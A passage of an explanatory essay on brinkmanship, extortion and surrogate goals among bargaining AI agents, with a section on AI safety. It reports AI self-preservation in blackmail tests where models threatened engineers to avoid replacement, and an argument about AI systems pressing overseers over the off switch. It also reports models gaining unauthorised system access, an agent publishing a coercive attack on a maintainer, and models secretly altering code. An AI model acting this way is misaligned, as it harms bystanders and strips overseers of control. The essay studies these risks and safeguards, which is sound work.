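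An agent may have no reason to back down on its own. Suppose a blackout would cost each of three owners 10 million dollars, and each agent could remove its own 3 per cent risk by making a concession that costs its owner 500,000 dollars. If one agent concedes, the total risk falls from 8.7 to 5.9 per cent, which saves its owner only about 280,000 dollars on average. If all three concede, each owner saves about 870,000 dollars on average, so all three gain, but each does better by leaving the concessions to the other two.

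The problem is different when one concession would end the danger for everyone. Suppose any one agent can prevent the blackout by spending 1 million dollars, and all must decide at once. Paying and holding out are equally good for an agent when there is a 10 per cent chance that all the others will hold out. With more agents, each can hold out more often while that chance stays at 10 per cent.

| Number of agents | How often each holds out | Chance of a blackout |
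|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 3 | 32 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 5 | 56 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| 10 | 77 per cent | 7.7 per cent |

So adding agents that could prevent the disaster makes the disaster more likely. The agents could solve this by talking or taking turns, but they would have to agree on who goes first.

Brinkmanship also becomes harder with more parties. A threat works only if the target expects to be safer after complying. If A and C each create a 3 per cent risk to win a concession from B, conceding to A lowers the total risk only from 5.9 to 3 per cent, and A can't promise that C will stop. B may reasonably decide to concede to neither.

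The people who would suffer most may have no part in the bargaining. In the flash crash, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Those investors hadn't chosen to take that risk in return for any gain. Similarly, if a blackout would cost the three grids' customers 90 million dollars, an 8.7 per cent risk of one costs them nearly 8 million on average. They would be far better off paying for all three concessions, which cost 1.5 million dollars in total. But the agents aren't bargaining with them, and if the customers did pay, the agents would have a reason to create the danger again.

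## How should the target of brinkmanship respond?

Yielding to brinkmanship usually ends the danger but rewards whoever created it. Refusing denies them that reward but risks the disaster. A target can also yield only some of the time, or try to redirect the threat towards something less harmful.

To compare these policies, suppose agents A and B must divide a saving of $1 million between their owners. An equal split would be fair, but A demands $700,000. A has connected a device to the shared line. If B refuses, the device makes a single random draw with a 10 per cent chance of causing a blackout. A blackout would cost each owner $9 million and leave nothing to divide. If there is no blackout, A accepts the equal split.

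### Always yielding and never yielding

Once A has made its demand, B's owner does better if B yields, because yielding leaves the owner with 300,000 dollars. Refusing brings a 90 per cent chance of gaining 500,000 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of losing 9 million, which is an average loss of 450,000.

But if A knows that B always yields, A has no reason to stop at 700,000. It could demand the whole million, and B would still do better by yielding. Other agents may then try the same thing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this may be why many people have a strong intuition against giving in. In Payne's war games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that they could safely escalate further than it would.

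If B never yields, A loses an average of 450,000 dollars by making its demand, whereas it would gain 500,000 by asking for a fair share. Knowing this should deter A. But A may not know B's policy, or may not believe it, and every demand it still makes carries the full 10 per cent chance of a blackout.

### Yielding some of the time

B can often deter A without refusing every time. Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a policy that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in a work of fiction. B gives in to an unfair demand just rarely enough that A would have done better, on average, by asking for a fair share.

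If a refusal only loses the deal, as in the earlier example of dividing 10 dollars, B has to keep the probability that it yields below the fair share divided by the demand, which here is 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

With the device, and in units of 100,000 dollars, a refusal gives A a 90 per cent chance of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 90. If B yields with probability q, the demand is unprofitable if

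7q + (1 − q)(0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 90) < 5

which means that q must be below 9.5/11.5, or 82.6 per cent. B then refuses about 17.4 per cent of demands, and a tenth of those refusals end in a blackout, so a blackout follows about 1.7 per cent of demands.

How B should respond changes a great deal if A minds the blackout less. In the table, B yields as often as it can without making the demand profitable for A, and the device always carries a 10 per cent risk.

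| What a blackout costs A | How often B can yield | Chance of a blackout per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million dollars | 82.6 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 1 million dollars | 42.9 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| Nothing | 20 per cent | 8 per cent |
| A likes it as much as a fair split | Never | 10 per cent |

Most of the penalty for an unfair demand comes from A's own share of the disaster. When that share is small, B has to refuse more often to deter A, and every refusal is dangerous for B. In the last row, even constant refusal doesn't deter A, because A is no worse off for having asked. An agent that doesn't mind the disaster is therefore the most dangerous to deter. This might be an agent whose operator rewards it only for winning concessions, or one that could continue from a copy elsewhere.

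Samin's own example is at the safe end of the range. In a game of Chicken, each driver gets −100 from a crash and 2 from a fair outcome, and a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the one who refuses with less, on average, than the fair outcome would give.

B also needs to know how much A would lose. Samin advises a target to refuse if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. If B can't tell whether a blackout would cost A 9 million dollars or nothing, it can yield only 20 per cent of the time if it wants to deter both kinds of opponent. It then runs an 8 per cent risk with each demand, even when a 1.7 per cent risk would have deterred the opponent.

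### Will the threatener foresee the policy?

A refusal policy benefits B's owner only by preventing demands. When B yields 82.6 per cent of the time, each demand that A still makes leaves B's owner with about 170,000 dollars on average, compared with 300,000 if B yields. If always yielding would not lead to larger demands, the policy has to deter about four in ten of the agents that would otherwise try brinkmanship to be worth having. If those agents lose nothing in a blackout, it has to deter three-quarters of them.

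Opponents will have trouble telling what the policy is, because one refusal looks the same whether B refuses a sixth of the time or always. B has to refuse when the draw calls for it, even though yielding would then be 750,000 dollars better on average. A human operator would be tempted to overrule the refusal. If the blackout happens, the owner will have to explain why a random number decided whether B refused. One commenter on Samin's post asks how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives.

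Samin expects capable agents to foresee all this, and so to rarely threaten each other or race to commit. Another commenter disagrees, because the threatener, A, faces the same choice as the target, B. If B gains by fixing its policy regardless of what A does, A may gain by making its demands regardless of B's policy. The commenter thinks some considerations favour the target and others the threatener. This seems right, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them can act as if the other's policy were already fixed.

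### What counts as fair, and what counts as a threat?

A might sincerely believe that 600,000 dollars is its fair share, perhaps because its batteries cost more to run. The policy works fairly well for a small disagreement like this. B can yield to a demand for 600,000 about 90 per cent of the time, so just under 1 per cent of such demands lead to a blackout. If A demands 900,000, B can yield only about 70 per cent of the time, and the risk of a blackout rises to 3 per cent.

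But A won't be deterred if it thinks it is only asking for what it deserves, and it may have its own policy of refusing offers it considers unfair. Real negotiations also cover many issues at once, so two honest agents could disagree widely about what is fair. A commenter points out that the policy might then be almost as bad as never yielding, unless the agents adjust their ideas of fairness after repeated refusals. If B adjusts, though, A could exploit it again by refusing offers in order to shift B's idea of fairness. Samin answers that B shouldn't adjust towards anything lopsided.

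Telling a threat from an ordinary risk is probably harder. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve, because refusing won't prevent future boulders. But if B's policy is to give way to natural dangers and resist threats, A has a reason to disguise its threat as a natural danger, for example by falsely reporting that its batteries have failed. Samin replies that a boulder somebody created to make you swerve is a threat, and that you should treat it as one. This rule is sensible if the agent knows where the boulder came from. But if A's batteries really have failed and B resists because it thinks A is lying, B risks a blackout without deterring anyone.

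### Giving the threat another target

Under all three policies, failed bargaining still leads to the blackout. A surrogate goal changes this. It is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

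In the grid dispute, before A makes any demand, B's owner could give B the new goal of preventing A from destroying the money of A's owner. B is to be exactly as averse to the destruction of 9 million dollars as to a blackout. Once A has checked that B really has this goal, A can replace its device with one that has a 10 per cent chance of destroying 9 million dollars of its owner's money if B refuses. The new device is as bad for A as the old one and puts the same pressure on B, so B still yields 82.6 per cent of the time. But if B refuses and the draw goes badly, the money is destroyed and there is no blackout.

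So far, A has no reason to prefer the new device. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. Destroying 8.9 million dollars might then put as much pressure on B as a blackout that costs A 9 million, and A would save a little by switching.

B's owner still loses 200,000 dollars whenever B yields. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, is clear that the method doesn't stop extortion and only removes the harm from threats that somebody carries out. In principle, this helps most where refusal policies do worst. If a blackout would cost A nothing, the substitute could be equally cheap, such as displaying a particular pattern on a screen. The 8 per cent of demands that would have ended in a blackout would end in a pattern instead. (Anyone can display a pattern, though, so B should presumably respond only to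 agents that could have caused a blackout.)

### When would a surrogate goal work?

The new goal mustn't distort the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. For example, B shouldn't spend its owner's money to stop strangers from wasting their own. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing, chosen because such spheres don't turn up by accident. The goal could instead become active only when somebody makes a threat, but then B would have to recognise threats reliably.

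A also has to believe that B has the goal. Once B has it, B would rather keep it secret, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. An owner who hasn't installed the goal might also pretend to have done so. Baumann thinks advanced AI systems might get around this by simulating each other faithfully, or by having the goal from the start. If A remains unconvinced, A threatens the blackout and B responds just as before, so the attempt does little harm.

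The surrogate threat should be about as attractive to A as the original. This is difficult because causing a blackout could lead to legal action against A's owner, while destroying its own money might be legal. B will face more surrogate threats if they are easier to make than the original, and A will keep threatening the blackout if they are harder. A probably also knows more than B about how much each threat would damage A's reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem.

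A blackout threatens everyone on the network, whereas burning money puts pressure only on agents with the matching surrogate goal. If A wants concessions from several owners at once, it may therefore prefer the blackout. Baumann raises this problem for a family whose members each choose a different surrogate, and he thinks coordinating their choices would be hard.

The method also requires A to be able to swap one danger for the other. A can do this when the danger comes from a device it connected itself. But if a power station has failed and the frequency is already falling, A can remove the danger only by discharging its batteries, which is what B wanted it to do. Surrogate goals therefore suit brinkmanship better when the threatener creates the risk than when it merely declines to help.

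An owner who can credibly change an agent's goals could make it refuse every threat instead of giving it a surrogate goal. Baumann objects that threateners lose from such a change, so they may punish it to discourage others from doing the same, and the punishment would fall on something the owner really cares about. He admits that this argument isn't decisive. Oesterheld identified a related gap in the theory, which DiGiovanni discusses. Showing that a surrogate goal beats an agent's default behaviour doesn't show that it beats every other change the owner could make.

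### A safer game of Chicken

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements. These leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without them, however the parties would have bargained, so the parties can accept one without agreeing on who would have won.

In Chicken, the drivers could avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will agree to the toss if each expects the other to give way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses a similar example, in which somebody has to decide whether two people should play Chicken or receive 5 dollars each. The better option for the two people depends on how they would play Chicken.

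Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a version of Chicken that avoids the problem. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives them more. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, so it becomes useful if the players can pay each other.

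Before playing, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They also bind themselves to do whatever the table below prescribes.

| What they write (first, second) | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with a probability of 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
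| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged. In both versions, daring is the better choice if the other player is less than one-sixth likely to dare. Nobody ends up worse off in any row, and a clash that would certainly have ended in a crash now does so only five times in twelve.

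The new game has to keep some of the danger of a crash, or replace it with something equally unpleasant. If daring became safe, both players would dare more often, and the new game would no longer be guaranteed to improve on the old one.

The result assumes that the players can bind themselves jointly and that they treat two games with the same structure in the same way. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

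Another design, like the simulated war described earlier, leaves the original strategies in place until they clash. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over which values to give a powerful successor. One always demands half. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause committing it to try to seize control without using the device, provided the other has a matching clause. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this renegotiation. The outcome could still be terrible, but both agents prefer it to the device being used.

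Agents are still tempted to demand more when failure does less harm. An agent that would demand 50 per cent if it expected to meet nobody with such a clause might instead demand 60 per cent from everyone, including those without one. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether agents have to rule this out before others will take part. If they do, an owner should probably install a surrogate goal before the agent decides what to demand, so that it already cares about the surrogate threat when it sets its demands.

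### An attempt with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they believe is the first experimental work on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money. A successful method would make the model yield to both versions equally often.

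Some models seemed inclined never to yield, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often yielded to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend 100 dollars on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Before the test, the researchers adjusted the models' instructions to reduce both problems.

They then compared several ways of installing the goal. Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, gave the closest match between its responses to the two kinds of threat. A three-step method came a close second. In three requests, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and decides how to respond to the rewritten version. Because the requests are separate, the last one doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, so the model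 can't refuse for that reason.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where someone might burn money without making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. It had little or no effect on the models' general ability. But with GPT-3.5, it produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threats.

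The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026, and the researchers did their fine-tuning in 2024. The choices were also simple, since a model could only yield or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real target could do other things, such as answer negative advertising with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

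The experiment covered only the target's side. The scenarios fixed the threats in advance, so no opponent had to inspect the agent, believe that it cared about burned money and decide to threaten that instead. The threats also didn't involve a shared risk that might get out of hand. The Center on Long-Term Risk is now building a benchmark to test how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, but it says its very limited capacity is slowing the work.

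## What does this mean for the safety of AI agents?

Surrogate goals and refusal policies limit the damage after somebody else has made a threat. Owners also have to keep their own agents from making threats. An agent that bargains for its owner may run risks the owner never approved, although both want the same concession and disagree only about how much danger it is worth. An agent might also use the risk of a catastrophe to force a concession from the people who oversee it, perhaps a promise not to switch it off.

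### Risks the owner never approved

Suppose agent A's owner tells it to keep battery costs down and doesn't mention blackouts. In each dispute, A runs a total blackout risk of 3 per cent before the neighbour gives way. It has a better than even chance of getting through twenty disputes without a blackout, and its record would then show 20 million dollars saved. An owner who judges A by its results would probably give it more authority.

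The owner might even approve of the agent's brinkmanship after working out the odds, since the owner gains an average of about $700,000 per dispute. But if a blackout would cost customers $90 million, they lose an average of $2.7 million per dispute. So making agents obey their owners would not be enough to protect everyone else.

In early 2026, a real agent seems to have used pressure its owner had not asked for. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions and tools. It submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

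The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the maintainer's account, reprinted in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone.

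Nobody has verified the operator's story. The maintainer estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent. An earlier post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity by day and night, which he considers good evidence of autonomy. The attack wasn't brinkmanship, because only the maintainer's reputation was at risk.

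### Bargaining over the off switch

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the most detailed argument that AI systems and people might fail to settle their disputes peacefully. He considers future systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He uses a standard political science model in which two sides either divide some resources or fight over them. Fighting destroys some of the resources, and the winner gets the rest.

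If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect to get 40 per cent of the original total, on average, by fighting. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives each more than 40 per cent. In the model, the two sides keep the peace as long as they agree about their chances of winning and can trust each other to keep the deal.

Goldstein thinks both conditions could easily fail. If each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 per cent from war, and no division can give both that much. AI systems and people would have no past wars with each other to learn from. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, and nobody can reliably read a model's plans from its weights. People might also assume that machines will always be obedient tools and treat their own victory as certain. Goldstein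 acknowledges that the two sides could agree about the odds even if the outcome is hard to predict, but he expects them to analyse the evidence differently and to bluff.

Trust would be difficult because AI systems keep getting more powerful. Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now but only 10 per cent in ten years, and a war at either time destroys a fifth of the resources at stake. The resources are worth 100 now and another 300 later, and whoever wins a war now gets what is left of both. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 400, or 224, to people. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 now. In ten years, the AI systems could expect to get 72 per cent of the 300 by fighting, so they would leave people at most 28 per cent, or 84. Peace is therefore worth at most 184 to people, less than fighting now. The AI systems could promise people more, but nothing would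 make them keep the promise.

An off switch raises the same problem. An AI system that accepts one becomes less powerful, so it is less able to hold people to whatever they promised in return. People who give up the switch also lose power, and with it some of their ability to hold the AI system to its promises. Goldstein therefore thinks compromise would be unusually difficult.

Once a war has started, shared customs can help to limit it. Goldstein draws on Schelling's idea of focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.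 The custom of sparing civilians helps because both sides have civilians to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or cities to lose, and their data centres might be inside our cities.

The same problems would affect brinkmanship, although the wars in this argument start by decision and brinkmanship creates a danger that neither side fully controls. Disagreement about the odds resembles the uncertainty about resolve that causes crises in Powell's models. The lack of trust would also weaken an agent's threat. An agent that creates a danger to get rid of its off switch has to promise that the danger will end afterwards, but overseers who give up the switch lose their main means of punishing a broken promise. They might prefer to face the danger while they still have the switch.

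### Objections to Goldstein's argument

Goldstein says the argument covers only a middle range of AI power, because much weaker systems would pose little risk and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. If AI improved as quickly as he fears, it might not stay in this range for long.

Another objection is that AI systems are not a single party. Thousands of agents working for competing companies may have no more reason to act together than the companies do. Goldstein replies that the agents wouldn't need a government, because most wars are civil wars and even loosely organised guerrillas can disrupt a state. The objection matters less for brinkmanship, since one agent controlling one dangerous system would be enough to raise the risk of disaster.

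Unlike a government facing a foreign rival, overseers can also run copies of an agent through simulated disputes, retrain it and limit its powers before a real dispute begins. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt the comparison with war between states, but it depends on whether agents behave in tests as they would elsewhere.

Some of Goldstein's remedies could also make an AI system better at bargaining. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. Borrowing from Leo Szilard, he also suggests publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, so that each side knows what it would lose by attacking. Having more to lose would lower an AI system's critical risk. But a protected territory could help it survive a disaster that harmed everyone else, which would raise its critical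 risk.

### Has a deployed agent practised brinkmanship?

A brief search of the news found no case of a deployed agent deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to win a concession. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since companies don't publish every incident and observers might mistake brinkmanship for a malfunction.

An AI agent has been used for extortion. Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* describes JadePuffer, an agent that broke into a server, encrypted 1,342 configuration files and demanded payment in bitcoin. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET told the newspaper that a human operator had most likely chosen the victim. Only the victim stood to lose its data, so there was no shared disaster. The agent had also deleted the key, so paying couldn't recover the files, and a victim who knew this would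 have had no reason to pay.

The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved no bargaining, but they show that an agent can have access to dangerous systems without its owner knowing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic identified them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

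### What the blackmail tests showed

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models could threaten the people who planned to replace them. In one scenario, the model could threaten to reveal an engineer's affair unless he kept the model running. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers designed the scenarios to be extreme, so these rates are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

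Revealing the affair would harm the engineer but do little harm to the model. A brinkmanship test would give the model control of something like the power grid and check whether it let the risk of a blackout rise until the engineer cancelled the plan to replace it. The blackmail tests show that models from several companies would use leverage against their overseers when a scenario offered it, but not whether a model would raise a shared risk in this way.

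Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero in these tests. But Haiku 4.5 often said it recognised the scenarios as tests. In the model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the model's results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

The training experiments in *Teaching Claude why* are more informative than the scores of zero. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values and ethics reduced the rate to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples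 in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma.

Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on artificial test scenarios, but misbehaved much more often than later Opus models in situations unlike its training. So a model that has learned not to reveal affairs might still withhold battery power. In their summer 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues found models secretly altering code, helping with fraud and misbehaving in other ways in simulated jobs.

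### Removing what brinkmanship needs

Most safety measures take away the means of raising a shared risk, the willingness to bear it, or the prospect of a concession.

The surest approach is probably to give the agent no way to raise a shared risk. In the grid example, a simple controller could discharge both sets of batteries whenever the frequency fell below a fixed level. The agents could still bargain hard afterwards over who should pay, but neither could make a blackout more likely by waiting. Blocking dangerous commands would not stop agent A, because it creates the danger by doing nothing.

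Such limits make an agent less useful, and some owners won't accept them. The Shamblog quotes a security writer on OpenClaw: "It's only useful when it's dangerous." Owners also have to know what their agents can reach, and Anthropic's testers did not know this about theirs.

If an agent must control something dangerous, its owner can require human approval before it escalates. Approving each step separately would let small risks add up, so the owner should approve a limit on the total risk for the whole dispute. With a limit of 5 per cent and a risk of 2 per cent per round, A could hold out for two rounds but would have to give in before the third. Someone other than A should estimate the risk, since A could hold out longer by understating it.

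An agent also has to get approval to wait, and there has to be a safe default for when nobody answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that the company now uses in its tests. If a model aggressively probes its testing environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task is sensible in a test, but if the same safeguard stopped agent A during a power failure, the batteries might stay idle, which would make the blackout more likely. The safe default for A is to discharge the batteries and then call a human.

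A pause helps when the agents' responses to each other create the danger, as in the flash crash. It can also give a human time to understand the dispute. But a pause makes things worse if the grid's frequency keeps falling in the meantime, so both agents should be required to discharge enough power to hold the frequency steady until the pause ends.

Giving an agent goals that take account of harm to everyone usually lowers its critical risk, as in the earlier example of the customers' losses. Anthropic's results suggest that developers can teach such concerns more effectively by explaining the reasons for them. But nobody can be sure that an agent will still act on these goals in an unfamiliar crisis, and an agent that expects its own shutdown to harm people might think a threat is justified. Giving agents such goals therefore works best together with limits on what they can do.

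An agent that wants to threaten its overseers won't ask for their approval, but they could make sure that a threat would gain it nothing. For example, they could give the decision to shut it down to people whom it can't contact and who have no authority to bargain. But the agent has to know about this arrangement and believe it's real, or it may create the danger anyway.

### Testing for it

Tests don't remove any of these conditions, but they can show which agents need tighter limits. Since deadlines, goals and even the language of the prompt can change how a model behaves, a model that passes in one setting may fail in another. A useful set of tests would vary the deadline, the agent's goal and the opponent, with some opponents that always yield and others that never do. It should also include disputes between the agent and its own overseer.

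The number of runs matters too. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario, which they considered enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank the models. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, so testing every combination of two deadlines, three goals and four opponents would take about 7,200. That is affordable for short games but could be expensive for long simulated jobs. More runs also won't help if the model recognises the tests.

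### Does restraint invite exploitation?

An agent known to avoid any shared danger may become an easy target, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without deadlines. A developer that trains its agents to be cautious might therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

One reply is that an agent can show restraint without giving in. It can refuse to create a danger and still reject a bad price, ask a regulator to decide or take the dispute to court. When somebody else creates the danger, it can use a refusal policy or a surrogate goal. These options help less when a dispute will end in a blackout within ninety seconds, which is another reason to let a simple controller discharge the batteries automatically.

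Restraint may also be less expensive than it looks. In the war of attrition described earlier, the owners gain nothing on average by holding out instead of paying at once. Holding out also creates a blackout risk of about 5.3 per cent, which would cost customers 4.7 million dollars on average if a blackout costs them 90 million. But this comparison covers only a single dispute, and an agent that always pays may face many more disputes.

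A rule that applies to every agent on the network would reduce this problem, because no owner would lose by being the only cautious one. The network operator could require automatic discharge as a condition of connecting. States have no comparable authority above them, so the dilemma is harder to escape in a military crisis.

The dilemma mostly disappears when an agent deals with its legitimate overseers. They want to be able to overrule it, so it should give way to them. The remaining worry is that an impostor or a thief might give the orders.

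### Human control of nuclear launch

France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The three Western states set out their position in a joint paper in 2022. China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited the Dead Hand, is not on Horowitz's list and appears to have made no such pledge.

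The pledges are useful but limited. Other governments can't easily verify them, and they would still allow an AI system to advise a leader to stand firm or to manage a naval blockade. Horowitz points to other measures that cover more of these uses, including a declaration on responsible military use of AI that sixty countries have endorsed. He also suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about their autonomous systems. This could help a government tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which the models in Payne's games could not do.

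In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer argues that the focus on machines that launch nuclear weapons is a mistake. He thinks no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing than elected ones. Armed forces need help finding moving targets, but they have little use for AI in nuclear launches because they usually choose those targets in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

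Singer worries more about how people will behave. The race to lead in AI makes governments feel less secure, and they find it hard to judge either their own systems or their rivals'. AI also helps to guide hypersonic weapons that can manoeuvre around defences, which could cut the time for deciding how to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. So Singer would prioritise limits on these weapons over bans on letting AI launch weapons, which he regards as symbolic.

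Singer is probably right that a human leader with bad information and little time is the more likely cause of a nuclear war in the near future. But his argument that leaders won't delegate is weaker if they have less and less time to decide. Short warning times could make a state less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike, and Horowitz argues that this makes a state more willing to take risks with automation. Even a leader who keeps the final decision can depend on a machine for information about what is happening.

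Singer's argument also doesn't extend far beyond nuclear weapons. Companies already delegate trading, and cyberattacks don't need a president's approval. The person running the agent MJ Rathbun gave it broad freedom as a social experiment and kept it running for six days after it attacked someone.
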